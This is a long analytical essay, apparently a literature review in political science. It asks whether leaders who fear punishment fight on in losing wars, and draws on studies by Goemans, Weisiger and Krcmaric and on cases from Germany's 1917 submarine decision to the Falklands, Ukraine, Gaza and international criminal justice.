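The extreme outcomes may follow directly from the refusal to make concessions. If a leader rejects every compromise, his war will probably end in victory or defeat, even if he never chooses a riskier way to fight. The outcomes therefore may not show that leaders were gambling, though they look like the best evidence for it because a ruler who was only playing for time would have no reason to seek them.

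Prorok's main case is Jonas Savimbi, who led the rebel movement UNITA in Angola. Talks at Gbadolite in 1989 and agreements signed in 1991 and 1994 failed to bring peace, and Savimbi kept fighting even as his chances of winning dwindled. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and UNITA's surviving leaders signed a ceasefire about six weeks later. Prorok argues that Savimbi's fear of punishment helped cause the earlier failures. But UNITA was also close to military defeat by the time he died, which may partly explain why peace came so quickly.

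Prorok's later research was published as *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015). In a summary of it, she concluded that the best opportunities for peace come only after leaders who weren't responsible for the war take over. Her example was Colombia, where peace talks with the FARC guerrillas began in 2012, soon after both sides had changed leaders. The two sides signed a peace agreement in 2016.

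Both examples show how hard it can be to decide who is responsible. The FARC's new leader, Rodrigo Londoño, had been a guerrilla for decades, and the men who made peace in Angola had served under Savimbi. Under Croco's definition, their political ties to the previous leaders would probably make them culpable. The difference may have been more personal. Because nobody identifies the whole war with a lieutenant, he can sometimes accept terms that the movement's founder can't.

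In a conference paper, Horowitz describes earlier findings on how regime type affects the length of civil wars as mixed. In his own results, highly authoritarian governments have shorter civil wars, as Goemans's theory predicts, but democracies have longer ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

Of the explanations Horowitz compared, he found the most support for constraints on making concessions and the least for differences in how well regimes tolerate the burdens of war. A democratic president may want to give rebels self-government but be unable to get it through parliament, while a dictator can just sign the agreement. This constraint would lengthen a war even if the president had nothing to fear after leaving office. It would also lengthen wars the government was winning, which Goemans's theory doesn't cover.

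Governments at war with rebels also risk coups by their own officers. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) reports that nearly one in four of the world's coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. A ruler may therefore be overthrown before he can settle or win the war, and concessions that would satisfy the rebels may provoke a coup.

### Can a ruler's fear cause a very destructive war?

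Weisiger accepts that leaders sometimes fight for private reasons against their people's interests, but argues that these wars can be long or intense, but not both. A leader can keep such a war going only while he can persuade people that it serves the country. When the fighting is heavy, they soon see that it doesn't. Soldiers and officials then ignore his orders, or someone more willing to negotiate replaces him. When the fighting is light, people take less notice and the war can go on longer.

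His examples are the 1982 Falklands War and the war between France and Turkish nationalists from 1919 to 1921, in which domestic politics kept the leaders from escalating and eventually forced a settlement. He thinks the most destructive wars usually come from a commitment problem. A country that expects to decline fears that a rising enemy will later break any agreement, so it fights on until it has removed the danger. In his data, wars were unusually destructive and hard to settle when the balance of power had shifted a lot beforehand.

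This conflicts with Goemans's finding that wars lost by mixed regimes are longer and bloodier. Weisiger's argument also exposes a puzzle in the theory. If a ruler's opponents are strong enough to imprison him after a moderate defeat, it isn't clear why they would let him continue a disastrous war. They may find it hard to act together until a defeat shows everyone that he has failed. Officers may also be reluctant to overthrow a government while the enemy is advancing. But a war that kills hundreds of thousands of people is hard to hide, and these obstacles should weaken as it goes on.

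A better answer may be that the generals, landowners and senior officials around the ruler are afraid too. They could lose their property or their lives in a revolution, and they may think a disappointing peace would start one. If so, the people best placed to stop the war have the same reason as the ruler to continue it, and those who would prefer peace have no say. A mixed regime could then fight a long and intense war for domestic reasons, despite Weisiger's argument. Weisiger's limits should still apply in a regime where only the ruler had anything to fear.

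Distrust of the enemy, rather than rulers' fear of punishment, may also explain the bloody wars of mixed regimes. Goemans himself points out that peace terms usually make the winner stronger, so the loser needs some assurance that more demands won't follow. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its main border defences, and Germany invaded the rest of the Czech lands the following March. A leader who refuses terms like those may be protecting his country rather than himself. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare mixed regimes with other losing countries that had experienced similar shifts in power before the war. If mixed regimes still fought for longer, distrust of the enemy would be a less likely explanation.

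### Ending a war and starting one

"Mixed regime" is at best a rough label for the rulers Goemans had in mind. A country with honest elections that bars half its people from voting might score in the middle of a democracy scale, and so might one where everybody can vote but the government rigs the count. Their rulers don't necessarily face the same danger after a defeat. A modern test should measure repression and exclusion separately, and should estimate what each leader had to fear before the war turned against him. Debs and Goemans took a step in this direction with a bargaining model that starts from a leader's own prospects.

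On present evidence, a ruler who took his country into a war and expects prison or death after even a modest defeat is fairly likely to be slow to accept one. Such rulers are probably more common in mixed regimes than in democracies or harsh dictatorships. The claim that mixed regimes as a group fight on longest is much less certain, because the direct evidence comes from a small number of wars and later studies mostly tested the effect of a leader's responsibility for the war. The civil-war findings give the claim little support.

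Mixed regimes do not necessarily start the most wars. If the ruler in the earlier example, for whom office is worth 1 and punishment −2, has a 15% chance of being overthrown at peace and would fall after any defeat, he needs at least an 85% chance of victory to justify starting a war. Once he is losing one, any chance of victory justifies continuing. Unless he is already close to being overthrown, he should therefore be very cautious about starting a war but very reluctant to end one he is losing. He would usually find himself in a losing war because he had misjudged the odds, been attacked by another country, or been drawn in by an ally.

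## Do the records of particular wars show leaders gambling to save themselves?

Goemans and his colleagues have studied Imperial Germany more closely than any other case, and its records are unusually open. After the old regime fell in 1918, the new republic searched its files and questioned its leaders. Among other things, it investigated the January 1917 decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which allowed submarines, or U-boats, to sink any merchant ship near Britain without warning, including neutral ships. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, collects much of a parliamentary committee's 1920 report on the decision, along with the memoirs of several participants. Goemans and Fey argue that the decision was a gamble by rulers who expected an ordinary peace to ruin them.

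### From a peace offer to the submarine campaign

At the end of 1916 Germany was holding its lines, but its generals no longer expected to win on land. Its enemies had more men and money, and the British blockade was cutting off food and raw materials. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to negotiate. He had encouraged the American president, Woodrow Wilson, for months to call for peace talks, and on 12 December Germany and its allies made their own peace offer, without naming terms. Bethmann hoped for a reply that would help him resist the navy, which wanted to starve Britain into peace.

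David Lloyd George, who had just become British prime minister, answered on 19 December. He told Parliament that peace required "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", and he blamed the war on the arrogance of Prussia's military caste. According to Goemans and Fey, British leaders knew that Germany would reject such terms.

Wilson's note reached Berlin two days later. In it, he asked all the countries at war to state their aims so that everyone could compare them, and Germany avoided the question in its reply. Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff, who had taken over the army command that August, saw Wilson's initiative as an obstacle. On 22 December the high command warned that Hindenburg could not take responsibility for the course of the war unless the submarine campaign began by the end of January.

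On the same day the head of the naval staff, Holtzendorff (1916), made the detailed case to Hindenburg in *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*. He promised that Britain would ask for peace within five months. He reckoned that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied the country. In five months the U-boats would sink 3 million tons, and fear would keep away another 1.2 million tons of neutral ships, for a total loss of about 39%. Britain would also need extra ships because the world harvest had been poor and it would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia. He wanted to do everything possible to avoid war with the United States, short of giving up the one weapon he thought could win. If the Americans did join the war, he expected that there would be too few ships to bring many of their soldiers to Europe.

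On 8 January 1917 the military leaders agreed to go ahead, and to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann refused. When he arrived at headquarters the next morning, they had in effect already decided. Emperor Wilhelm II sided with the generals, Bethmann did not oppose them, and they set the start for 1 February.

The committee whose report Gay reprints concluded that everyone involved clearly expected war with the United States. Hindenburg's own words make this slightly less certain. Goemans and Fey quote him as counting on war with America, but in the committee's translated report he counts only on the possibility of it. In late January Wilson renewed his offer to arrange talks, but some of the U-boats had already sailed, and Bethmann's advisers told him it was too late to recall them. The United States entered the war on 6 April.

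### Was it a bad bet for Germany?

For several months the U-boats sank at least as many ships as the navy had promised, but Britain organised convoys, rationed food and fought on. The campaign's failure doesn't show that it was a bad bet when Germany chose it.

Suppose ordinary Germans valued victory at 100, a compromise peace at 40 and total defeat at 0. By the threshold rule, they should have wanted the campaign only if it had at least a 40% chance of success. But if the real alternative was slow exhaustion, worth perhaps 10, a 10% chance was enough. Members of an elite who expected a revolution after a compromise might have valued that compromise at only 5, and so accepted a 5% chance. Their private fears would therefore have made a large difference only if Germany could have obtained a tolerable compromise.

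Nobody knows whether Germany could have negotiated an acceptable peace. Six of the committee's seven members thought there had been an opportunity for peace talks, though they did not establish that talks would have produced acceptable terms. They pointed out that Britain depended on American credit and that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had just discouraged banks from lending more. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, had opposed the submarine campaign but still thought peace had been unattainable. In the memoir that Gay excerpts, he argues that only a completely broken Germany could have accepted the Allies' demands. Governments often soften their opening demands, but Germany launched the campaign before anyone could find out whether the Allies would.

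The leaders' own estimates of the odds are also uncertain. Holtzendorff called success guaranteed, and a general who believed him wasn't strictly gambling. Goemans and Fey show that others were less confident. Bethmann had called the campaign an all-or-nothing gamble. Ludendorff said in early 1917 that he did not expect the campaign to bring England to its knees, only to leave it so short of ships that it would accept a "sensible peace". When Bethmann asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, the naval staff asked him what he thought would happen by autumn without the U-boats. Goemans and Fey take this as an admission that the campaign was a last-gasp gamble, but it was also a reasonable answer if the Allies weren't going to offer better terms.

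### Did the elite fear an ordinary peace?

In the 1912 election the Social Democrats became the largest party in the German parliament, but aristocrats, industrialists and officials still dominated the state. The war then demanded enormous sacrifices from workers. Goemans and Fey argue that the elite could compensate them with political reform or with the spoils of victory, and that it found reform intolerable. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned of an "insufficient peace" that would give returning soldiers nothing but higher taxes, and many people thought such a peace would bring down the monarchy.

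Germany's war aims fit this account. Officials planned to settle "reliable" Germans on a strip of Polish land, and the emperor wanted to give deserving soldiers plots in territory taken from Belgium and France. Payments from the defeated countries would keep taxes down. In *War Termination in Historical Perspective*, Herwig quotes Alfred Hugenberg, chief director of the arms manufacturer Krupp, who expected the soldiers to return with a greater sense of their own power. Hugenberg advised his fellow industrialists to distract the public with fantasies of new territory in order to avoid trouble at home.

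These remarks explain why powerful people wanted a large victory, but they contain little about U-boats. In the papers from December and January, the men who made the decision wrote about shipping, harvests and the mood of the army. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign secretary, said he would reject the campaign if someone showed him another way to a "reasonable peace", but he didn't say for whom it had to be reasonable. The link between fear of revolution and the decision of 9 January is therefore an inference, though several historians have also drawn it.

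It is also unclear how much the decision-makers personally had to fear. Goemans and Fey write that a revolution threatened the elite's lives, but most of their evidence concerns power, privilege and taxes. Hindenburg and Ludendorff were national heroes, and neither was likely to go to prison after a compromise. Even after total defeat, the personal consequences were mild. Wilhelm went into exile in the Netherlands, Ludendorff spent a few months in Sweden, and German voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925. They may have expected much worse in January 1917, but there is little evidence of what they expected.

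### The chancellor who resisted

Bethmann had held off the submarine campaign for a year. In March 1916 he persuaded the emperor to overrule the army and the navy, because the navy could spare only 17 boats for the waters around Britain. If fear for their positions makes leaders gamble, Bethmann, as head of the government, should have been among the most eager to gamble.

One explanation is that Germany had no single leader. Bethmann owed his job to the emperor, and by 1917 the emperor would not defy the generals. In October 1916 the Catholic Centre Party had announced that it would back the campaign as soon as Hindenburg and Ludendorff demanded it, which gave the two generals a majority in parliament. Opposing the campaign therefore endangered Bethmann's career more than its failure would. That December Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of parliament, wrote in his diary that the chancellor would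 soon be out of office unless he yielded. Self-preservation could explain why Bethmann gave way, but he would have been protecting his job by obeying the people who could dismiss him rather than by betting on a victory.

Bethmann gave other reasons in the memoir that Gay excerpts. He writes that resigning would have changed nothing and would have alarmed Germany's allies. He had no other plan for ending the war. He also thought the odds had improved, since Germany now had many more U-boats, Britain was short of grain, and the German army had defeated Romania. The generals forced him out that July anyway.

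Bethmann may also have been less afraid of reform than the men around him. In April 1917 he got the emperor to promise changes to Prussia's voting system, which gave the rich far more say than the poor. A leader who is willing to reward the public with greater voting power doesn't need conquests to do so, and on Goemans and Fey's reasoning he therefore has less need to gamble. Bethmann would then be an exception that supports their theory. But this explanation could too easily excuse cases that don't fit the theory, unless historians can establish each man's attitude to reform from evidence that predates the decision.

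### Why Britain let Germany take the risk

The British cabinet heard on 28 December that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine warfare from March. Goemans and Fey argue that Britain could have prevented this only by offering the German elite enough to keep it in power, which was far more than Germany could expect to win by fighting. British leaders saw no need to concede so much. The head of the army, General William Robertson, assured Lloyd George that Britain would win eventually, though not in 1917. The government could also reward workers with the vote, and in 1918 it more than doubled the electorate. In the model, Germany's leaders had supporters who were harder to please than Britain's, so no settlement would have suited both sides.

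British confidence may have been misplaced. Lanoszka and Hunzeker, in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, point out that the Allies were almost insolvent and losing soldiers faster than they could replace them. They found cabinet minutes in which British leaders picked out the few pieces of good news from grim reports. Secret talks would have carried little risk, because the Allies could have resumed fighting if the talks failed. Lanoszka and Hunzeker think the Allies refused to talk for the sake of honour. Germany had invaded Belgium and would not apologise, and by the end of 1916 the Allies had come to believe that only destroying the German regime would wipe out the insult.

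Distrust could have led to the same refusal. Weisiger describes a kind of commitment problem in which leaders who believe an enemy is aggressive by nature expect it to break any agreement, so they insist on replacing its government. Lloyd George's attack on the Prussian military caste fits this explanation as well as it fits honour. Germany never offered an apology and full compensation for Belgium with the German regime left in place. Such an offer might have satisfied Allied leaders who cared about honour, but not those who distrusted Germany.

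The Allied position makes the German case harder to interpret, whatever the reason for that position. If the Allies meant to remove Germany's rulers, those rulers had good reason to fear a peace on Allied terms, even if their own people would never have revolted.

### The offensives of 1918

Russia's collapse gave Germany another chance to settle. Reiter, in *How Wars End*, asks why Germany did not accept a return to the prewar position in the west when it had just conquered vast territories in the east. Instead the German army attacked in France on 21 March 1918, hoping to win before the Americans arrived in large numbers. Herwig reports that almost all the senior field commanders saw the attack as Germany's last chance. By 5 April the Germans had suffered more than 300,000 casualties without breaking the Allies. Goemans and Fey note that Ludendorff launched four more offensives after the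 first had failed, using up trained assault troops he could not replace.

Lanoszka and Hunzeker call this gambling for resurrection. They argue that the Allied refusal to talk in 1916 had convinced German leaders that anything short of total victory meant total defeat. That is truncated punishment, but here the enemy imposes it on the whole country, so a leader with nothing personal at stake might have made the same choice.

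Some of the evidence doesn't fit a desperate gamble. Ludendorff was optimistic in November 1917, according to Gerwarth's review of David Stevenson's *1917*. A general who expects to win is making an ordinary decision, even if he is wrong. Ludendorff also left almost a million soldiers in the east to hold the conquered land. If he had been staking everything on a breakthrough in France, he would have sent as many of them west as he could.

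The end of the war fits the theory even less well. A leader with nothing more to lose should fight to the last, but on 1 October 1918 Ludendorff told his staff that continuing was senseless and demanded an immediate armistice. Herwig thinks he wanted to save the army from destruction. Ludendorff also proposed that liberals and Social Democrats join the government and take the blame for the defeat. By then, at least, he evidently thought a larger disaster would be worse for the army, the institution he cared about most. The admirals did plan a final attack on the British fleet that month, but they wanted it for honour and the navy's future rebirth, not because they expected it to win the war, and their sailors mutinied.

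### Distrust and nationalism as rival explanations

A commitment problem could have produced both the submarine campaign and the offensives. German leaders believed that time favored the enemy, and a country that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to strike now even if its rulers are in no personal danger. This logic of preventive war fits the 1918 offensive especially well because American troops were on their way.

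Goemans and Fey reject this explanation for January 1917. They argue that Germany's new demands were mostly economic and that its government was willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, although holding Belgium would have made a future war easier to fight. But the army opposed that concession, and the army won the argument over the U-boats. According to the committee's report in Gay, two days before the decision the high command had a pledge on the provisional restoration of Belgium struck out of a telegram to Washington. The civilian government's willingness to restore Belgium is therefore weak evidence about the motives of the generals who insisted on the campaign.

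In *Biting the Bullet* (2023), Rathbun argues that a nationalist moral outlook explains both the distrust and the resistance to reform. German nationalists believed their enemies had no scruples and would break any agreement. They also despised demands for democracy as selfish class politics that divided a nation fighting for survival. In *Dying in Vain* (2023), he gives a similar explanation of why Germany's war aims grew as its position worsened. Goemans and Fey think the elite wanted spoils to buy off the survivors, while Rathbun thinks the army wanted gains large enough to justify the sacrifices its soldiers had already made.

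The explanations differ in what they imply about German politics:

| Explanation | What leaders should have demanded | Who should have supported fighting on | What might have changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolution | Land and money to give to the public | People with privileges to lose | A secure place in a reformed state |
| Distrust of the enemy | Defensible borders and buffer states | Anyone who expected another war | Guarantees against a future attack |
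| Nationalist morality | Gains that matched the sacrifice | Nationalists of every class | Very little short of victory |

Territorial demands alone are poor evidence of leaders' motives, because the same strip of Polish land could reward settlers, protect the border and honour the dead. It is more useful to look at who wanted to continue the war. Support for annexations extended well beyond the elite. Goemans and Fey quote an association of workers' organisations that wanted an indemnity and a secure livelihood, and they take this as a sign that the elite's plan to buy off the workers could have succeeded. But it also shows that people with no privileges to protect wanted more than a return to the old borders. Bethmann and Helfferich had high positions to lose, yet they opposed unrestricted U-boat warfare. Rathbun treats Bethmann as a realist who judged policies by their consequences, unlike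 the nationalist right. This view of him explains his opposition more directly than fear of revolution does.

However, nationalist morality does not easily explain Hugenberg's advice, since he was recommending a distraction. Fear of reform did motivate some powerful Germans, and it probably helped make a compromise peace unacceptable in Berlin. Whether Germany would have held back its U-boats without that fear is much less certain. Its worsening position and the Allies' terms would have given even a selfless government serious reasons to consider using them.

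### The Falklands War

On 2 April 1982 Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina had claimed since 1833. The junta had taken power in 1976, and its security forces had made as many as 30,000 people disappear. By 1982 the economy was doing badly, unions and political parties were growing bolder, and the armed forces were becoming divided. Recovering the islands was one of the few popular things the junta could still achieve. Weisiger finds that these pressures led it to take a risk that earlier Argentine governments had declined.

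But the junta badly underestimated the risk. Britain kept fewer than fifty marines on the islands, planned to withdraw its only patrol ship from the area, and had seemed willing to discuss giving up sovereignty. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta, later said he had considered a British military response "scarcely possible and totally improbable". The invasion was therefore a diversionary war that the junta thought was fairly likely to succeed.

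The junta gambled for resurrection after Britain sent a fleet. The invasion had made the junta popular overnight, and its survival now depended on keeping the islands. It refused any settlement that didn't guarantee eventual Argentine sovereignty, even as its chance of holding the islands shrank. When the garrison surrendered on 14 June, Galtieri still wanted to continue the war in some form, and Argentina might have been able to harass the islands from the air for months. He summoned a crowd to the main square in Buenos Aires to rally support, but the crowd turned on him, and the armed forces were already blaming one another for the defeat. The war ended after about ten weeks because Galtieri could no longer make others fight it, so its length understates how willing he was to prolong it.

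### Putin in Ukraine and Netanyahu in Gaza

Commentators have applied the same idea to two recent wars. Researchers don't yet have either government's private papers, so any claim about the leaders' personal motives is an inference from their actions and what they stood to lose.

Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 looks more like the misjudgement of a ruler who felt safe than a desperate gamble. He had dominated Russia for more than two decades, changed the constitution so that he could stay in office until 2036, and imprisoned his best-known opponent. He also seems to have expected a quick victory.

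The case that Putin gambled later, by refusing to stop the war, is stronger. His attack on Kyiv failed within weeks. In September 2022, after a successful Ukrainian counter-attack, he called up 300,000 reservists and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, which made any later compromise look more like a defeat. He had started the war, so he was a culpable leader in Croco's sense. In June 2023 the mercenary commander Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, which showed that a badly run war could endanger Putin at home.

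The way Putin fought the war suggests that he was not gambling to save himself. In 2024 and 2025 the Russian army advanced slowly and with heavy losses, in a war of attrition rather than a gamble on a dramatic reversal. Putin avoided a second mass call-up and open war with NATO, although a gambler might have tried something that drastic. He also controlled the police and the main television channels, so he could probably have presented a partial gain as a victory and stayed in power. Distrust of the West, or a belief that Ukraine belongs with Russia, would explain his demands for limits on Ukraine's army and alliances at least as well as fear for his own position would.

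It is also not clear that ordinary Russians would punish Putin for continuing the war. Rathbun describes a survey experiment in *Dying in Vain* in which a sample of the Russian public answered questions about an imaginary war. People whose morality puts loyalty to the group first kept fighting for much longer than others. Respondents who fought to the end raised their demands over time, even though Russia was suffering disproportionate casualties. People who feel this way would continue a war with heavy casualties even if they didn't fear being punished themselves, and so might a leader who shared their outlook. But it is easier to be stubborn in an imaginary war, and the Russians who could overthrow Putin are a small group that a public survey won't reach.

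Benjamin Netanyahu has been accused of prolonging the war in Gaza to stay in power as Israel's prime minister, which he has denied. Loughborough University's *Modern wars can fail when leaders put themselves first* lists the allegation among the examples in a 2026 study by Tom Waldman, an expert on war and strategy, but gives no evidence for or against it.

The circumstantial case rests on Netanyahu's position at home. He was on trial for corruption, many Israelis blamed him for failing to prevent the Hamas attack of October 2023, and his majority depended on far-right partners who threatened to leave if he ended the war. One of them, Itamar Ben-Gvir, took his party out of the government when a ceasefire began in January 2025 and brought it back in March, after Israel resumed its bombing.

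Netanyahu also had reasons to continue the war that were unrelated to his career. Hamas still had hostages and armed men in Gaza, and he argued that if Israel stopped too soon, Hamas would recover and attack again, which is a commitment problem. Many Israelis who disliked him shared this worry. He accepted ceasefires in January and October 2025 over the objections of his far-right partners, although American pressure may explain that better than indifference to his political survival.

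Netanyahu allegedly benefited from the war continuing, which held his coalition together and delayed accountability for the October attack. Even if the allegation is true, he wasn't gambling for resurrection, because Israel was much stronger than Hamas and he wasn't counting on an unlikely victory to rescue him.

### What records can reveal about motive

Good records can eliminate some explanations. Germany's leaders discussed the danger of war with the United States at length in their own papers, so they didn't enter that war out of ignorance. Weisiger points out that the Argentine junta gave the order to invade the Falklands on 26 March 1982 and that the fleet sailed two days later. Large union protests began only on 30 March, which rules out the claim in some early accounts that the junta invaded to distract people from them.

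Public statements are much weaker evidence. Chancellor Bethmann's *Address to the Reichstag on the German Policy of Unrestricted U-boat Warfare* (1917) opens with the Allies' refusal to negotiate, but in his memoir he calls the arrival of Hindenburg and Ludendorff at the head of the army the decisive factor. Memoirs, however, are written with hindsight. Ludendorff later suggested that he would have voted differently on 9 January if Bethmann had told him that Russia might collapse. Bethmann replied in his memoir that Ludendorff had known as much about that possibility as he did.

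Even complete and honest records might not show whether a ruler was acting for himself or for his country, because he may not have separated the two in his own mind. A Prussian conservative who believed that Germany could not survive without its monarchy would have written the same memorandum whether he was thinking of the nation or of his own estate. Historians can make some progress by comparing people who attended the same meetings and had the same information but stood to lose different things. This works only if those people also held similar beliefs, and Bethmann and Ludendorff did not.

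Famous cases also cannot show how often leaders gamble, because historians would have paid far less attention to a frightened ruler who accepted a disappointing peace. Goemans and Fey chose Germany because its decision arguably changed the course of history, and they claim only to show that their mechanism operated once.

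## Do leaders fight on when they have no safe way out?

A sudden change that made retirement dangerous for some rulers but not for others would reveal more than individual cases, and something like that happened in 1998. That October, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London. A Spanish judge wanted to try him for murder and torture under his rule. No country had ever arrested another country's former leader for international crimes, the category that includes war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Three months earlier, governments had adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in 2002.

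Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, treats 1998 as the point after which exile stopped being safe for culpable leaders, meaning those who presided over atrocities. Croco uses the term differently, for leaders who were responsible for a war. If leaders care about what happens to them after office, the change should have made Krcmaric's culpable leaders less willing to flee and more willing to fight on, without changing how other leaders behaved.

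### Amin, Taylor and Gaddafi

Idi Amin's regime killed several hundred thousand people, but he never stood trial. He fled the advancing Tanzanian army in 1979 and lived in Libya and then in Saudi Arabia, where he died in 2003. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went into exile in Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went into exile on the French Riviera.

In 2011 Amin's first host, Muammar Gaddafi, faced the same choice. Several countries offered him refuge as rebels advanced on Tripoli, but he stayed, and rebels captured and killed him that October. In *The Price of Justice*, an early draft of his research, Krcmaric (2014) argues that Gaddafi couldn't trust the offers because no host could promise to resist foreign pressure for long.

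The case of Charles Taylor of Liberia had already shown that a promise of safe exile could be broken. In 2003 he gave up power in return for refuge in Nigeria, whose president said publicly that he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped to arrange the deal, then demanded that Nigeria give him up, and President George W. Bush refused to meet the Nigerian president until Nigeria did so. Nigeria gave way in 2006. A court for Sierra Leone, where Taylor's forces had also committed atrocities, later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

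A ruler in office has an army to protect him from foreign courts. Once he leaves, he depends on a host country that usually gains little by sheltering him. In the threshold rule, exile is a form of settling, so its safety affects S. Suppose a leader values office at 100, a comfortable exile at 50, a foreign prison at 10 and death in defeat at 0. If exile is safe, he needs a 50% chance of victory to make fighting on worthwhile. If there is a 75% chance that his host will hand him over, exile is worth 20 to him, and a 20% chance of victory is enough.

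Gaddafi may have fought on for reasons other than the lack of a safe way out. He vowed to die in Libya as a martyr on 22 February 2011, four days before the United Nations Security Council referred Libya to the ICC and four months before the Court issued a warrant for him. Speeches like that are weak evidence, but he also had loyal troops, plenty of money and 42 years' experience of staying in power. Amin's army had largely fallen apart by the time he fled, so he had little left to fight with.

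### Exile before and after 1998

Krcmaric compared leaders year by year, using Archigos data that he extended to 2010. He counted a leader as culpable from the year in which state forces began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians. He took account of how intense any civil war was, how many times people had tried to overthrow the government, whether the country was a democracy and how closely it voted with the West at the United Nations.

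Between 1960 and 1997, culpable leaders and other leaders went into exile at almost the same rate. From 1998, culpable leaders were about six times less likely to go, according to the 2018 article (about seven times in the earlier draft). Exile among other leaders hardly changed, so the drop probably wasn't part of a general decline in exile.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the draft, a culpable leader's odds of going into exile in a given year after 1998 were about 12% of another leader's, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 65%. An interval that wide suggests only one or two culpable leaders in the data went into exile after 1998. One more exile could have cut the estimated gap by a third or a half. Still, a difference this large between the two periods would occur by chance only about one time in forty.

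Many other things were changing in the 1990s. During the Cold War, a superpower often had a reason to look after a client leader who had lost power, but that reason had largely gone by 1998. Krcmaric checked for this by looking only at 1989 to 1997, and again found no significant difference between culpable leaders and others. Those nine years contain few exiles, so he could have missed a real difference. He also tested for the most likely break in culpable leaders' exile rate without specifying a date in advance, and the test picked 1997. But economists designed that test to find out whether a series drifts at random or keeps returning to a trend. It identifies the date where a break fits best as a by-product, without showing how likely it is that a break occurred.

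Pinochet's arrest and the Rome Statute came too close together for annual data to separate their effects. Krcmaric gives more weight to the arrest because the court created by the statute has no police and can't try crimes committed before July 2002. NATO's war over Kosovo began five months after the arrest, and brutal rulers may also have concluded from it that foreign governments had become less tolerant of them.

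His measure also combines whether a leader loses power with whether the leader then flees. If culpable leaders had become better at holding on to power, fewer would have gone into exile even if none feared a foreign court. Controlling for attempted revolts helps, but a comparison limited to leaders who were about to fall would be more convincing. There have probably been too few such leaders since 1998 to make that comparison.

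### Longer wars and fewer atrocities

In the draft, Krcmaric also examined how long governments and rebel groups fought in civil wars. At any given moment, a war that began between 1998 and 2010 was about 48% less likely to end if a culpable leader was in power. For wars that began between 1960 and 1997, the difference was about 21% and not statistically significant.

The draft gives good reason to think that recent wars under culpable leaders have been long, but much less reason to think that 1998 made them longer. A result can be significant in one period and not in another even when the two estimates barely differ, and chance would produce a gap as large as the one here nearly one time in five. A long war also doesn't show that the leader gambled, since he may only have been stalling.

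The same threat may also discourage rulers from committing atrocities, because rulers who want to keep exile available have a reason to avoid them. *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric's doctoral dissertation (2015), reports that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. This drop is harder to attribute to international justice than the decline in exile is, because the new threat applied to every leader who might consider mass killing, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that reduced atrocities after the Cold War could account for part of the drop.

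If both effects are real, the threat of trial could easily do more good than harm. Suppose that in 100 civil wars that would each last five years, 30 rulers would commit atrocities if they had nothing to fear abroad. If the threat cuts that number to six, but those six fight for twice as long, total fighting rises by only 6%, from 500 years to 530, and 24 rulers refrain from mass killing. But the threat can't deter atrocities that a ruler committed before it appeared. It only makes him harder to remove, and he has little reason to stop killing if he already expects life in prison.

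*The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2020), a book based on the dissertation, adds a study of Blaise Compaoré, who ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years. He fled to Côte d'Ivoire after mass protests in October 2014, without a civil war. In 2022 a Burkinabe court sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment for his part in the murder of his predecessor, but Côte d'Ivoire has not handed him over. Exile can apparently still protect a ruler whose crimes attract little pressure from abroad.

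### When the Court makes a difference

Krcmaric studied a worldwide change, while Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, studied the ICC's actions in particular conflicts. Her data cover every pair of government and rebel group that fought a civil war between 2002 and 2013. She measured the Court's involvement on a scale that rises with each step, from a preliminary examination to warrants and trials. Active involvement made a war significantly less likely to end, but only where leaders on the two sides faced a relatively low risk of punishment at home. The effect faded as that risk rose.

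The values from the earlier example help explain why. Suppose that retirement at home under a reliable amnesty is also worth 50 to a leader, and that a court, if it is involved, has a 75% chance of getting hold of him wherever he retires:

| The leader's best alternative to fighting | Chance of victory he needs if no court is involved | Chance he needs if a court is pursuing him |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement at home, where his opponents would leave him alone | 50% | 20% |
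| Exile, because his opponents at home would kill him | 50% | 20% |
| None, because his opponents would kill him and no country would take him | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

The Court changes nothing for the leader in the bottom row because he has no safe retirement to lose. Prorok's result makes sense if most of the leaders in danger at home were in that position. Krcmaric's argument is about the leader in the middle row, who is also in danger at home but could once have escaped abroad. The two accounts therefore differ on leaders whose own countries would punish them, and a study that recorded which of those leaders had a country willing to take them in could test both.

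The Court may get involved in wars that would have been hard to end anyway. Prorok's result held up when she allowed for this, but the Court had opened investigations in only eight countries by the end of 2013. A few wars that were hard to end, such as those in Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, could therefore strongly influence her result.

### Rebels are more likely to run

In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim found that international justice had the opposite effect on exile among rebels. She collected data on 434 rebel leaders, 93 of whom went into exile at least once after their war began. Leaders implicated in serious crimes were more likely to flee when their home country's law required it to punish war crimes, and when the ICC was more deeply involved there. The effects were small, about 1% and 1.5% respectively in any one year. Other rebel leaders showed no similar pattern.

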